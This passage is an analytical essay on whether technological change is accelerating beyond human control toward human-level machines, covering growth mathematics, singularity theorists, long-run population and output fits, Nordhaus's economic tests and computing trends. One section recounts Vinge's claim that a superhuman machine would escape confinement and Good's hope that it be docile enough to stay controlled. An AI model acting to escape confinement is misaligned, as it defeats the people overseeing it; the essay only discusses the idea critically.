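# Is technology accelerating beyond human control toward human-level machines?

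## What the premise claims and where it came from

Accelerating change is an idea from futures studies, the field that tries to foresee long-run social and technical developments. Its supporters hold that science and technology advance faster in each period than in the one before. Some also believe that people are losing control over where technology goes, and that the process leads to machines with roughly human intelligence or more. Many people who forecast the coming decades start by assuming that these beliefs are true.

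Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that the prominent debates about AI's future are fundamentally philosophical disagreements about the history of technological change, though they appear to be about the technology itself. If they are right, anyone judging a forecast of human-level machines also has to judge the forecaster's reading of history.

### Three claims in one

The premise breaks into three claims:

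1. Technical change is accelerating.
2. The course of technical change is escaping human control.
3. Technical change is leading to machines that can do nearly all intellectual work as well as people.

Any of these claims can be true while the others are false. A government could speed up research by raising its budget faster every year and still decide what the researchers work on. Control can also be lost without acceleration. In *Autonomous Technology*, the political theorist Langdon Winner (1977) remarks that if no further breakthrough ever came, "we would still face a host of problems" about technology's place in human life. Human-level machines could arrive without acceleration too. A quantity that grows by a steady 3% a year eventually passes any fixed threshold, so if some fixed amount of computing power and know-how is enough for human-level intelligence, steady growth will reach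 that amount.

Acceleration also does not guarantee thinking machines, because computers could improve at a rising rate for decades while nobody worked out how to program them to think. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, the best-known advocate of the premise, grants this in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), where he calls hardware on the scale of the brain "a necessary but not sufficient condition" for human levels of ability. Evidence for one claim therefore supports another only with a further argument, and that argument is usually what people dispute.

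### What counts as acceleration

Acceleration strictly means that the percentage growth rate of some stated measure rises over time. Many authors use the word more loosely, calling steady exponential growth "accelerating" because each year's addition is bigger than the last, even though the percentage growth rate stays constant. Kurzweil does so openly, describing one of his formulas as giving "'accelerating' (i.e., exponentially growing) returns".

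Exponential growth follows the equation

dx/dt = k·x

where x is the measure, t is time and k is the growth rate. The doubling time is about 0.69/k and stays the same for ever. At 7% a year, x doubles roughly every ten years, whether it starts at one or at a billion.

An S-curve adds a ceiling L:

dx/dt = k·x·(1 − x/L)

While x is small compared with L, the bracket is close to 1 and the curve looks exponential. At 1% of the ceiling, the growth rate is still 99% of k, a difference too small to detect in ordinary noisy data. The yearly additions peak at half the ceiling, then shrink towards zero. A forecaster can therefore learn very little from exponential data alone about where the curve will bend.

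Faster-than-exponential growth needs only a small change to the first equation:

dx/dt = k·x^(1+e), with e greater than zero

(The e here is just a small positive number.) Dividing both sides by x gives a percentage growth rate of k·x^e, which rises as x rises: the bigger the thing is, the faster it grows in proportion to its size. If x starts at x₀, the solution is

x(t) = x₀ / (1 − e·k·x₀^e·t)^(1/e)

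and the bracket falls to zero when t = 1/(e·k·x₀^e). At that date x is infinite. Any e above zero has this effect, however small, though a small e puts the date further off.

If e = 1 and x starts at 1 with an initial growth rate of 5% a year, the first doubling takes ten years, the second five, and the third two and a half. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so the sum 10 + 5 + 2.5 + 1.25 + … never exceeds 20, and x doubles infinitely many times within 20 years. Growth at a steady 5% would have multiplied x by only about 2.7 over the same period. If e = 0.1 instead, each doubling takes about 7% less time than the last, and x becomes infinite after 200 years.

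Even careful writers confuse exponential growth with growth whose doubling time keeps shrinking. In *Appendix L*, a critical discussion of Kurzweil, the historian Michael Bess supposes that progress doubles in fourteen years, then in seven, then in three and a half. The fifteenth doubling would take about eight hours. Bess reasonably finds this absurd, but he blames "the nature of exponential trends", when the absurdity comes from halving the doubling time. In an exponential trend, every doubling would take fourteen years, and fifteen would take 210. Nothing physical becomes infinite, so a real process that followed Bess's curve would have to leave it before the date when the curve reaches infinity, and the equation can't be used to predict when or how.

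### Two meanings of "out of control"

Talk of lost control mixes two ideas. The autonomy of technology is the thesis that technical development as a whole follows its own course, which people cannot choose or redirect. Its most famous defender is the French sociologist Jacques Ellul, and Winner's book is the standard study of it. Machine autonomy is a particular system's ability to work without human direction. A dishwasher has a little of it, but that doesn't put the course of technology beyond human control. An arms race might be beyond any participant's power to stop even if every weapon in it needed a human to fire it.

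The American futurist John Smart offers a clear example of an argument that slides from one to the other. Dale Carrico, a critic of futurist writing, quotes Smart's "Laws of Technology" at length in a 2006 commentary for IEET, the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. Smart's opening law is that "Technology learns ten million times faster than you do." The support he gives for it is that rates of communication, computation and replication in technology run about ten million times faster than in genetic systems. (So the comparison is with biological evolution, and "you" have dropped out of it. The multiple moves around too: Steve (2004), in *More Things Change*, a blog post from a conference panel, has Smart putting it at 100 million.)

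Smart's next law is that humans are "selective catalysts, not controllers" of technological development. He argues that development is directed mainly by information latent in the laws of the universe and by technology's "own emerging learning capacity", and only secondarily by human intent. Smart earlier measured machines' "learning" by how quickly they process and copy signals. Here he treats it as something that steers the history of technology, even though a chip's speed has no bearing on who decides which chips to build.

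Carrico's own objection is slightly different. He is willing to agree that no single person or group controls technical development, and at first he read the law that way. But he objects that Smart's explanation has "no human beings in this picture at all", when in his view the direction of development comes from continual compromise among the people with a stake in it. Smart does allow that societies can "massively delay and dampen" harmful technologies, including nuclear proliferation, and greatly speed up beneficial ones, which is more influence than the word "catalyst" suggests.

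Machine autonomy could lead to the autonomy of technology itself. If machines came to do most research and also choose its direction, people would have less say over what comes next. Someone who argues this way has to show that machines are taking over the choice of direction, not just that they can do the research unaided. The two kinds of autonomy are easy to confuse in public debate. *Is the AI "Revolution" the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (Technology and Society, 2026) criticizes US Senator Bernie Sanders, and virtually every influential American who speaks about AI, for describing it as an independent force acting on society from outside, while most scholars of the subject think that society shapes its technologies.

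### From von Neumann to Vinge

Histories of the idea usually start with one sentence in an obituary of the mathematician John von Neumann, who died in 1957. In *John von Neumann*, his friend Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about "the ever accelerating progress of technology", which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity" in human history, beyond which human affairs as we know them could not continue. In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function breaks down, often by going to infinity. The quoted words are Ulam's paraphrase, though Kurzweil later printed them as a quotation from von Neumann. They contain nothing about intelligent machines, although von Neumann spent part of his last years on a theory of automata.

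In his 1955 Fortune essay *Can We Survive Technology?*, von Neumann argued that the accelerating industrial revolution had run out of room. In his view, it had been safe from the mid-eighteenth to the early twentieth century because it could keep spreading over more territory and larger political units. He also wrote, in a passage reproduced by the quotation archive organism.earth, that technologies and the sciences behind them are so intertwined that suppressing one would, in the long run, mean giving up technological progress altogether. He did not forecast thinking machines in the essay.

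That forecast came from the British statistician I. J. Good (1966), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, and reasoned that it could design better machines, setting off an "intelligence explosion". His argument does not require technology in general to have been accelerating beforehand, and he had no thesis about the direction of history. He raised control only as a proviso about the machine itself, that it be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

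The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) combined all three claims in *Technological Singularity*. He called the acceleration of technological progress the central feature of the twentieth century and predicted that it would produce greater-than-human intelligence, which he expected between 2005 and 2030. He thought this intelligence might arise through computers, large networks and their users, close links between people and machines, or biology. After that he foresaw "an exponential runaway beyond any hope of control".

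Vinge gave two reasons for expecting control to fail. The first was competition: even if every government understood and feared the danger, he wrote, each advance in automation would bring such a large economic and military advantage that a ban would only ensure that somebody else got there first. The second was that people could not confine a superhuman machine, because a mind running a million times faster than its keepers would find a way out. The competition argument is about the autonomy of technology, and an international agreement that held would count against it. The confinement argument is about machine autonomy, and whether it is right depends on engineering.

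Vinge was also more open than many of his successors about how the prediction could fail. He wrote that if single neurons compute far more than most researchers believed, hardware progress might level off in the early 2000s because no machines could automate the design work, and the runaway would never start. He distinguished his idea from that of von Neumann, who seemed to him to be "thinking of normal progress". Vinge considered superhuman intelligence the essential part of the idea, and thought that without it there would be only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed".

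### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil tried to express acceleration as a mathematical law. He argued that any evolutionary process uses the products of one stage to build the next, so its rate of progress grows exponentially, and that technology continues biological evolution by other means. He also argued that a process attracts more resources as it becomes more effective, which increases the rate of exponential growth itself.

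In his model of computing, V is computing power per unit of cost and W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers. He assumes that V is proportional to W, and that W grows at a rate proportional to V because better computers help engineers design their successors. W's growth rate is then proportional to W itself, so W grows exponentially. To get acceleration in the strict sense, he adds a third quantity, N, the money spent on computing, and assumes that it grows exponentially too. W now grows at a rate proportional to N times V, so its percentage growth rate rises with N. The result is a double exponential, a curve whose percentage growth rate itself grows exponentially.

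(The final formula in the essay does not quite express this. It reduces to an exponential of t squared, whose growth rate rises only in a straight line. The model's equations, solved correctly, do give a double exponential, and so does the curve that Kurzweil fits to 49 calculators and computers of the twentieth century.)

On that fitted curve, the doubling time for calculations per second per $1,000 falls from about four years in 1900 to a little over one year in 2000. By this measure, growth is accelerating in the strict sense. In the model, all of the acceleration comes from N, the spending term. Companies and governments decide how much to spend, and if spending levels off, growth goes back to a plain exponential.

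Kurzweil's most quoted figure has much less support. He predicts 20,000 years of progress in the twenty-first century, measured at the rate of 2000, based on his claim that the overall rate of progress doubles every decade. Crediting each decade with the rate it reaches at its end reproduces the figure, since 10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024) = 20,460. Smooth doubling would give about 15,000. Either way, doubling every decade is exponential growth at a constant percentage rate. The unit, a "year of progress", also has no definition that would ensure two people got the same answer.

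Kurzweil answers the objection that every trend runs out by arguing that each method, or "paradigm", follows an S-curve, but when one is exhausted another takes over, so exponential growth continues. Computing had already passed through electromechanical machines, relays, vacuum tubes and transistors before it reached integrated circuits. On this account, a slowdown in any single technology cannot refute him. But he infers the pattern from four transitions in one industry, and nothing in his model ensures that the next paradigm will arrive in time to sustain the growth.

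*Machines of Loving Grace*, a critical account from 2025, describes the Singularity as the point where the rate of progress goes to infinity. That description fits the equation with e above zero better than it fits Kurzweil, who writes that growth rates "remain finite, albeit extraordinarily large" and that the change will look like a break only to people with today's minds. By the same reasoning, he expects progress to "literally get out of our control" because unenhanced humans will be unable to follow it, and he thinks people will catch up by merging with their machines.

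The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) sorted ideas about the "singularity" into three schools. He placed Kurzweil and Smart under accelerating change, Vinge under the "event horizon" (the future after superhuman minds is unpredictable), and Good and himself under the intelligence explosion. He argued that the schools support one another in their mild forms but conflict in their strong forms. If technology follows smooth curves that allow prediction decades ahead, then the arrival of smarter-than-human machines cannot make the future unpredictable or speed up research beyond the old trend. A forecaster who extends a trend past the arrival of human-level machines to 2099 therefore assumes that the machines will not change it.

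### Smart's universal version

Smart's theory is the broadest. A biography on Edge's *John Smart* page lists his themes as accelerating change, "computational autonomy" and the technological singularity. These nearly match the three parts of the premise, but the second is about machines. The Lifeboat Foundation's *Professor John M. Smart* page defines computational autonomy as "human-independent machine learning". Smart leads the Acceleration Studies Foundation, a nonprofit that dates from 2003 and held three conferences on accelerating change at Stanford University from 2003 to 2005.

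On its website, the foundation describes acceleration as a universal process that began shortly after the Big Bang, with the first large-scale structures and supermassive black holes. Its latest stage, on Earth and presumably on similar planets, is the digital learning system. The two main drivers the foundation proposes are "densification", or packing important processes into ever smaller spaces, and "dematerialization", or replacing physical activity with information and simulation. Smart expects these drivers to lead advanced civilisations into "inner space" rather than out among the stars.

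The foundation's position on control is milder than the "catalysts, not controllers" law. It says that "humanity doesn't fully control accelerating change." It regards the process as driven partly by human creativity and partly by human discovery, and considers it "our great responsibility" to guide it toward humane ends. Hardly anyone believes that humanity fully controls technology, and the foundation's claim is consistent with governments stopping some technologies and speeding up others.

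The cosmic claim has a different weakness, which is that a percentage growth rate needs a single measure, and no measure in common use applies to black holes, living cells and computer chips alike. The foundation cites Carl Sagan's Cosmic Calendar, Gerard Piel's *The Acceleration of History* and Kurzweil's work on technology in support, but these cover very different subjects and spans of time. The foundation acknowledges that science "has yet to validate" the processes that seem to drive and stabilise acceleration, and it is seeking funding to study why some technologies improve much faster than others and which of them will level off.

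## Long historical series: population, output and milestones

A test of long-run acceleration needs a single measure that reaches back thousands of years. World population and gross world product (the value of everything the world produces in a year) come close. Neither measures science or machine intelligence, but for most of history better technology mainly allowed more people to live, so population gives a rough idea of how fast technology was improving. Several researchers have fitted curves to these series, and some of the curves go to infinity in the first half of this century.

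### The doomsday formula

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, of the electrical engineering department at the University of Illinois, published an article in Science that put a date on infinite world population: Friday, 13 November 2026. Biologists usually assume that crowding slows a population down, which produces an S-curve. The three authors argued that people differ from fruit flies because they communicate. A larger human population can cooperate better against nature, they suggested, so its growth rate might rise with its size:

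dN/dt = a·N^(1 + 1/k)

This is the faster-than-exponential equation with 1/k in place of e. Its solution is

N = K / (t₀ − t)^k

where t₀ is doomsday. They fitted the curve to 24 published estimates of world population since the time of Christ and found K = 179 billion, k = 0.990 and t₀ = 2026.87, give or take five and a half years. Because k is so close to 1, dividing 179 billion by the number of years left gives roughly the right population, and each doubling takes about half of the remaining time. The typical error over two millennia was 7%.

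For the start of 1960 the formula gives 2.8 billion people, a little below the true figure of 3.0 billion. The real population was still ahead of the formula in 1994, as Willms notes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* The formula then quickly overshot, giving about 27 billion for 2020, when there were about 7.8 billion people. When the doomsday date passed, about 8.3 billion people were alive.

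Falling birth rates broke the trend. To match the formula, annual population growth would have had to rise from 1.5% in 1960 to 14% in 2020. Actual growth peaked at 2.1% in 1968 and has since halved, according to Roodman (2020) in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, written for the funder Open Philanthropy. His technical paper, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, cites United Nations figures showing that births per woman fell from 4.97 in the early 1950s to 2.47 in the late 2010s. People had smaller families as they grew richer, and famine and overcrowding had little to do with the decline.

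The prediction was partly a joke. Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D*, published when the article was new, said that von Foerster did not really believe the population would become infinite and wanted to draw attention to the case for birth control. Still, the formula fitted two thousand years of data and kept working for another three decades, and nothing in that record indicated that it would fail. The equation left out the link between income and family size, which had barely affected world population until the twentieth century.

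### Why more people might mean faster growth

In *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), the economist Michael Kremer supplied the economic reasoning that the 1960 article lacked. He starts from the fact that any number of people can use the same idea. If each person has the same small chance of inventing something, a population twice as large produces twice as many inventions, and everybody benefits from all of them. Technology's growth rate is then g·p, where p is population and g is the average person's inventiveness.

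Kremer combined this with the view of Thomas Malthus that population expands until income per person falls back to subsistence. Land is fixed, so each extra worker adds less than the last, and only better technology can raise the number of people that the land supports. Under these assumptions

growth rate of population = g·p / (1 − α)

where α measures how strongly output responds to extra labour. The growth rate is proportional to population, so e equals 1, almost exactly what the 1960 fit had found.

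To test this, Kremer assembled population estimates from one million BC to 1990 and compared the population at the start of each of 37 periods with the growth that followed. Each extra billion people was associated with growth about half a percentage point a year faster, and population accounted for 92% of the variation in growth rates. The share fell to 62% when he gave longer periods more weight, which he thought proper. He also checked whether the industrial revolution had produced the whole pattern. If his ancient estimates are roughly right, the acceleration began long before it. Population grew by less than 0.00073% a year between 200,000 and 10,000 BC, by 0.037% a year from then to the year 1, and by 0.073% a year from then to 1600.

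Kremer had one test that did not depend on a single world series. Before 1500, some parts of the world had no technological contact with others for thousands of years. If population drives invention, the larger regions should have moved ahead, and he found that they had. Large and small regions also differ in other ways, including climate and the available plants and animals, but this result is harder to dismiss as curve-fitting.

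In the full version of Kremer's model, people have fewer children once their incomes are high enough, and for plausible parameter values population, technology and income all settle into steady growth rather than accelerating without limit. His explanation of the past therefore does not imply explosive growth in the future. The feedback depended on extra output leading to more people, which no longer happens. Some economists think that machines able to do research could restore the feedback.

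### Hanson's three eras

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000), the economist Robin Hanson instead modeled history as a few eras of steady exponential growth with transitions between them. In his model, the growth rate rises only during a transition, when a small, fast-growing part of the economy becomes large enough to set the pace for the rest. He used 54 estimates of world product since two million BC, most of them compiled by the economic historian Brad De Long.

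In the version Hanson preferred, output doubled every 224,000 years among hunters and every 909 years among farmers, and it will double every 6.3 years once industry dominates. He joined each era to the next with the formula

C = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

where x and y are the outputs of the old and new economies and a sets how abruptly the new one takes over. Farming replaced hunting abruptly (a = 2.4). Industry and farming helped each other along, which made for a very slow handover (a = 0.094). The average error was 1.7%, against 10% for the best single hyperbola, which went to infinity in 2004. Hanson's curve has more adjustable numbers than a hyperbola, so a closer fit was to be expected.

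Hanson then considered another transition like the earlier ones, in which each era had grown more than a hundred times faster than the one before. A jump of that size would cut the doubling time from 6.3 years to between 1.3 and 2.3 weeks, which he thought the world might reach within a century. In the later version, Hanson (2000), he describes a doubling time of days. The estimate is based on three past jumps, and for one of them he had to compare the growth of animal brains with the growth of the human economy.

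He tested the method on data ending in 1900. A plain sum of four exponentials predicted that world product would grow 35-fold by 2000, and it grew 37-fold. His preferred model predicted only 22-fold growth, but it has since overestimated growth. With industry taking over around 2020, the formula implies that world product should have doubled about every 13 years in the first two decades of this century. By Roodman's figures, doubling took 19 years, from 2000 to 2019.

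### Roodman's random histories

Roodman wanted to know whether chance could explain the lurches in the record, and whether allowing for chance would get rid of the infinity. Roodman's paper models gross world product, y, with an equation that can be written informally as

growth rate of y = s·y^B + δ + random shocks

B takes the place of e, and the constant δ allows for decay, such as people forgetting knowledge. The shocks affect later growth, so a plague or a lucky invention can shift all later history forward or back by centuries. In one of twenty simulated histories starting from 10,000 BC, growth exploded by 3000 BC, while in others it still had not by AD 5000.

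Fitting the equation to estimates from 10,000 BC to 2019 gave a B of 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. That is well below Kremer's figure but still high enough for the equation to reach infinity, in 2047 in the median simulation, with a 95% range of 16 years either side. Starting from the size of the economy in 2019, and even allowing for chance, the probability that growth never explodes was about 1 in 10^69. That probability would apply to the world only if the equation were certainly right.

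Roodman's own checks give good reason to doubt his model. When he fitted it only to the data available before each date, output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile of its predictions, and every figure since 1990 was low. Purely random errors should not run in streaks like that. With his main series cut off in 2000, the model's median date for an explosion in output is 2031. Adding the next 19 years of data pushes that date back 16 years, to 2047.

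His results for income per person are even worse. The model's median history of output per head explodes by 6600 BC. In the United States, long one of the richest countries, output per head has grown at a remarkably steady rate of about 1.7% a year since 1820. If acceleration were a general law of technology, US growth should show some sign of it over those two centuries.

Roodman replies to this objection that the steadiness of the past two centuries needs explaining at least as much as the earlier acceleration, and that it could prove temporary. In standard growth theory, he points out, economists get steady growth by assuming that something, usually technology or population, grows at a constant rate for reasons outside the model. If every input depends on reinvested output, steady growth almost never happens, and the economy tends to run away or collapse. He does not expect infinite output,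 since the supply of usable energy sets a limit. When he added natural resources that production depletes, the simulated economy approached its explosion and then crashed to nothing. He concludes that the world economy is less stable than recent experience suggests. He names AI as the most plausible cause of a great increase in output, but his data do not include AI.

### Shrinking gaps between milestones

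Another way to look for acceleration is to measure the gaps between the great events of history. The French philosopher François Meyer did this in 1947 with four upswings in human development, which Roodman dates to 4500 BC, 550 BC, AD 1100 and 1750. The gaps are about 3,950, 1,650 and 650 years, each around 40% of the one before. If the gaps kept shrinking at that rate, the next upswing would have come in about 2010, and infinitely many more would follow before 2190.

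Kurzweil's version runs from the origin of life to the computer. He plotted the time from each event to the next against how long ago the event happened, using logarithmic scales for both. The points lie close to a straight line that slopes down towards the present. Critics accused him of choosing events that suited him. He responded in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) with a chart of 15 lists by different people and institutions, including Carl Sagan and the Encyclopaedia Britannica, which showed the same trend.

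That answer deals with Kurzweil's own bias but not with one that all the compilers share. They all looked back from the twentieth century, with far better records of recent times and more interest in them. The chart adds to this bias because the gap after an event can never be longer than the time since the event. If someone picks events 1,000, 500, 250 and 125 years ago just to cover every period in reasonable detail, the gaps halve each time and form a straight line on Kurzweil's axes, whatever happened in history. A chronicler in 1500 who chose events in the same way would have found history accelerating towards 1500. To separate real acceleration from this effect, somebody would have to compare lists made in different centuries, or fix a rule for what counts as a milestone before looking at the dates.

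The forecaster Theodore Modis, who had gathered many of the lists that Kurzweil used, concluded from them that change would slow rather than keep accelerating. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (2002), Modis defined a milestone's importance as the jump in complexity it brought multiplied by the time until the next milestone. He assumed that all the milestones were equally important, so a shorter gap implied a larger jump. Both an exponential and an S-curve could be fitted to the totals. Modis preferred the S-curve, on which the rate of change has already peaked and future milestones will come further and further apart.

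The same data points can fit both Modis's forecast of a slowdown and Kurzweil's forecast of a speed-up because the dates that would distinguish them are still in the future. Modis's forecast has no firmer basis than Kurzweil's. It uses the same lists and assumes that the milestones are equally important, so the origin of life counts as much as the internet.

### How much the ancient numbers can bear

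The population and output series avoid the problem of choosing events, but their early figures are partly guesswork. Roodman reports that one widely used database gives world population a margin of error of plus or minus 100% for 10,000 BC, 75% for AD 1 and 25% for 1700. The output figures are less certain still. For 10,000 BC, he multiplies an estimated four million people by a subsistence income of $400 a year. For many dates before 1500, he assumes that income per head rose and fell with population. His estimate of income per head therefore drops slightly after the Black Death, although historians think survivors in Europe were better off.

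The studies also share much of their data. Kremer, Hanson and Roodman all rely on an atlas of population history that Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones published in 1978. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) notes that the other standard source, the work of the economist Angus Maddison, draws heavily on the same atlas for its estimates before 1500. Agreement among the three studies about ancient growth therefore doesn't count as three separate confirmations. Mistakes in the sources also carry over into later studies. Hanson took a prehistoric population of half a million from a 1984 paper, but Roodman found that the area and density stated in that paper multiply to nearly ten million.

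Ben Garfinkel reviewed this evidence in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) and found very little support for a long hyperbolic trend. He accepts that growth sped up in the centuries around the industrial revolution. But he considers most of the earlier data extremely unreliable, and thinks a one-off change fits at least as well as a continuous acceleration. In the discussion that followed, he said the most likely alternative was irregular growth in each era, held down by a rough upper limit.

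Roodman replied that Garfinkel had mainly argued against growth rates exactly proportional to output (B = 1), when any B above zero makes modeled output reach infinity in finite time. He added that claiming one model fits the data better means little without saying how the errors should behave, which few people in the debate had done. Both points are fair. But he also agreed that acceleration may well have come in episodes, and that the episodes could all be over. He noted that Hanson's eras don't rule out a singularity, since a series of ever-faster eras would also lead to one.

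Testing cannot easily settle the matter because the fits rest on so few data points. Roodman's main series has 36 for twelve thousand years, and neighbouring points are closely related. Kremer observed that population and its growth rate both rise at an ever-increasing rate, and that a suitable exponential function of the date can replace population in his regression. Even the doomsday formula has close rivals. The blog post *End of the world in 2026?* gets a reasonable fit with doomsday moved to about 2100 and k raised to 1.17, and a sequel, *Verhulst correction to Doomsday model*, gets one by adding a limit to growth. These curves nearly coincide over the past, but one goes to infinity in seventy-odd years and another levels off.

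The series show that the world economy grows far faster now than it did a few thousand years ago, and no plausible error in the ancient figures could reverse that. They don't establish a law by which the acceleration would continue. Since the 1960s, population growth has slowed, and growth in world output has not sped up as the hyperbolic fits imply it should.

### Nordhaus's tests for a singularity

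In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017), the economist William Nordhaus asks what the economy should look like if a singularity were on the way. He argues that cheaper computing does not by itself make the whole economy grow faster, because production also needs labour, energy and materials. The effect depends on how easily information can replace these inputs. If producers can substitute it freely (an elasticity of substitution above 1), they shift towards the input that improves fastest, and its growth rate eventually determines that of the whole economy. If they can't, the slow-improving inputs limit growth and better computers eventually stop mattering.

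In a simulation from an early draft, described in Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model*, Nordhaus held labour constant, let capital improve by 10% a year and set the elasticity at 1.25. Economic growth accelerated even though the rate of innovation never changed. Acceleration of this kind would leave traces in ordinary economic statistics, and he looked for them in American data. *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a forum discussion of the paper, summarises six of his tests:

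| Expected as a singularity approaches | Finding | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity growth speeds up | It was slowing | Failed |
| Capital's share of income nears 100% | Rising, but about a century away | Passed |
| Capital goods become very cheap | Slow price falls, except for computers | Failed |
| Capital grows relative to output | It was slowly shrinking | Failed |
| Information dominates the capital stock | Rising, but more than a century away | Passed |
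| Wage growth speeds up | It was slowing | Failed |

Nordhaus also tested consumer spending. If people readily replaced other goods with fast-improving ones, products with falling prices should take a growing share of their budgets. Across 89 categories of American consumption from 1929 to 2012, he found that such products generally took a shrinking share. Counting this as another failed test would explain why Futurism reports two passes out of seven. Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near.

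Nordhaus's tests show what would have to change better than a fitted curve does, because each one uses something statisticians already measure. They are limited as a forecast because the data end in the 2010s, before companies used AI for much skilled work. Most of the signs would also appear only after machines had replaced a good deal of labour. The century-long waits come from extending slow trends in a straight line, so they would be far too long if the process were self-reinforcing. The failed tests are good evidence that no economic singularity was under way when Nordhaus looked, but much weaker evidence about whether one could begin after a sudden improvement in what machines can do.

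## Performance records of individual technologies

Population and world output reflect technology only indirectly. Researchers can measure the performance of some individual technologies directly, in some cases over more than a century. The best records cover computing, which also provides most of Kurzweil's evidence.

### How to build a performance curve

A researcher first picks a measure, such as a computer's operations per second per inflation-adjusted dollar of its price, and then lists machines with their dates. Many researchers keep only the record-breakers, the machines that beat all earlier ones, so missing data does little harm as long as the best machines are on the list. But a curve made of records can never fall, and it doesn't show how long it has been since the latest record.

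The researcher then plots the records on a logarithmic scale, where each step up the axis multiplies the measure by the same number. Exponential growth appears as a straight line, and acceleration appears as a line that bends upwards. A measure that goes from 1 to 10 to 100 to 1,000 at ten-year intervals grows by 26% a year throughout. One that goes from 1 to 10 to 1,000 to 1,000,000 over the same intervals grows by 26% a year in the first decade, 58% in the second and 100% in the third.

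Even the dates are partly a matter of choice. In *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* (2002), the Finnish computer scientist Ilkka Tuomi gives the example of a 16-kilobit memory chip, which is dated to 1976 if the measure is when customers could first buy it, but to about 1983 if the measure is how many the makers shipped. Choosing between dates seven years apart can make many irregular trends look like straight lines on a graph.

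### Computing before and after the Second World War

*The Progress of Computing* (Nordhaus, 2002) estimated that a dollar or an hour of labour could buy between one trillion and five trillion times as much computing as in 1900, a gain of 30–35% a year for a century. The published version, *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus, 2007), put the improvement since people calculated by hand at between 1.7 trillion and 76 trillion times, depending on the standard used.

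The average describes neither half of the century well. Nordhaus found perhaps a tenfold gain in the hundred years before the Second World War, or 2.3% a year. From 1940 to 2001, growth averaged 55% a year, a doubling every 19 months. Computing certainly accelerated, but on these figures most of the acceleration came in one burst, at about the time electronics replaced gears. By contrast, Kurzweil's curve shows the growth rate rising smoothly from 1900.

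The computer scientist Jim Gray gave a account closer to Kurzweil's in his Turing Award lecture, *What Next?* (1999). He measured performance for the price by multiplying operations per second by the number of bits in each operation, then dividing by the price of the system. This measure doubled every seven years from 1890 to 1960, every 2.3 years from 1955 to 1985 with transistors and other separate electronic parts, and every year from 1985, once engineers could fit very large circuits on a single chip. He credited the improvement in the last period to software as well as hardware.

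Gray and Nordhaus disagree most about the oldest machines. Gray's doubling every seven years would have made computing about 140 times better between 1890 and 1940, but Nordhaus found only about a tenfold gain in the whole century before the war. The case for smooth acceleration depends on steady early progress, where their estimates differ by a factor of more than ten. Gray's yearly doubling is also on the high side. The research group AI Impacts reports an estimate by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom (2008) that instructions per second per dollar grew tenfold every 5.6 years, or doubled every 20 months.

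### Does the doubling time keep shrinking?

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011) tested for acceleration more formally in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*. They used six series of records, compiled by Heebyung Koh and Christopher Magee, that track how much information people could store, send and process, and how much of each a dollar would buy. Five of the six go back to the nineteenth century, so they include punch cards and mechanical calculators. Koh and Magee had interpreted all six as roughly exponential.

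Nagy and colleagues fitted each series with

y = (1 + λ(α + βt))^(1/λ)

where α and β set the level and pace, and λ sets the shape. As λ approaches zero, the curve becomes an ordinary exponential. Differentiating the formula gives

dy/dt = β·y^(1 − λ)

which is the faster-than-exponential equation again, with −λ in place of e. A λ below zero therefore means acceleration, and it was below zero in all six series, by more than chance would readily explain. The margins of error on the dates when the curves reach infinity were far too wide for the dates to mean anything.

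They then tried two other shapes, Kurzweil's double exponential and a pair of ordinary exponentials joined at a single break, whose date the computer chose. They compared the shapes using a score that improves with a closer fit and worsens with each adjustable number. The curve with one break scored better than the curve that goes to infinity in five series out of six, while Kurzweil's double exponential scored worse than the curve that goes to infinity in four of the six. All these differences were small. The researchers could reject only the single exponential, and they declined to choose among the other curves.

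Progress in information technology sped up over more than a century, which is the best statistical evidence for acceleration in any group of technologies. It doesn't show whether the acceleration is lasting or happened only once, because the curves for the two possibilities almost coincide over the years with data and then, in the paper's words, "diverge wildly".

### Chips since 2000

Several of the trends have since slowed. Luke Muehlhauser and Lila Rieber (2014), in *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology*, collected examples for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute:

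- Processor clock speed, the number of cycles a chip runs through per second, stopped growing exponentially in 2004. Kurzweil had used an industry projection to extend the trend to 2016, and the real chips fell far short of it.
- The makers of DRAM, a computer's main working memory, quadrupled its capacity every three years for two decades. From 1998 they only doubled it every two years, and between 2006 and 2010 they managed one doubling in four years.
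- Hard-disk storage got exponentially cheaper for about 30 years, until floods in Thailand wrecked several factories in October 2011. Prices rose, and then stayed fairly flat.

Computations per dollar were still growing exponentially when Muehlhauser and Rieber wrote. Engineers had worked around the limit on clock speed by putting several processors on one chip. This roughly fits Kurzweil's idea of successive paradigms.

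In *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, the economists Coyle and Hampton (2023) extended the cost record closer to the present and accounted for new types of chip and cloud computing. They found that the cost of computation was still falling rapidly, but more slowly since the mid-2010s. Slower falls in cost mean longer doubling times, the reverse of the pattern Gray saw in 1999. Computing can keep improving very quickly in this way for a long time without accelerating.

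### The quarrel over Moore's law

In Edge's *What's Your Law?* (2004), Kurzweil cites Moore's law, the best-known regularity in computing, as an example of his law of accelerating returns. How well it supports his law depends on what Moore's law predicts and whether that prediction held.

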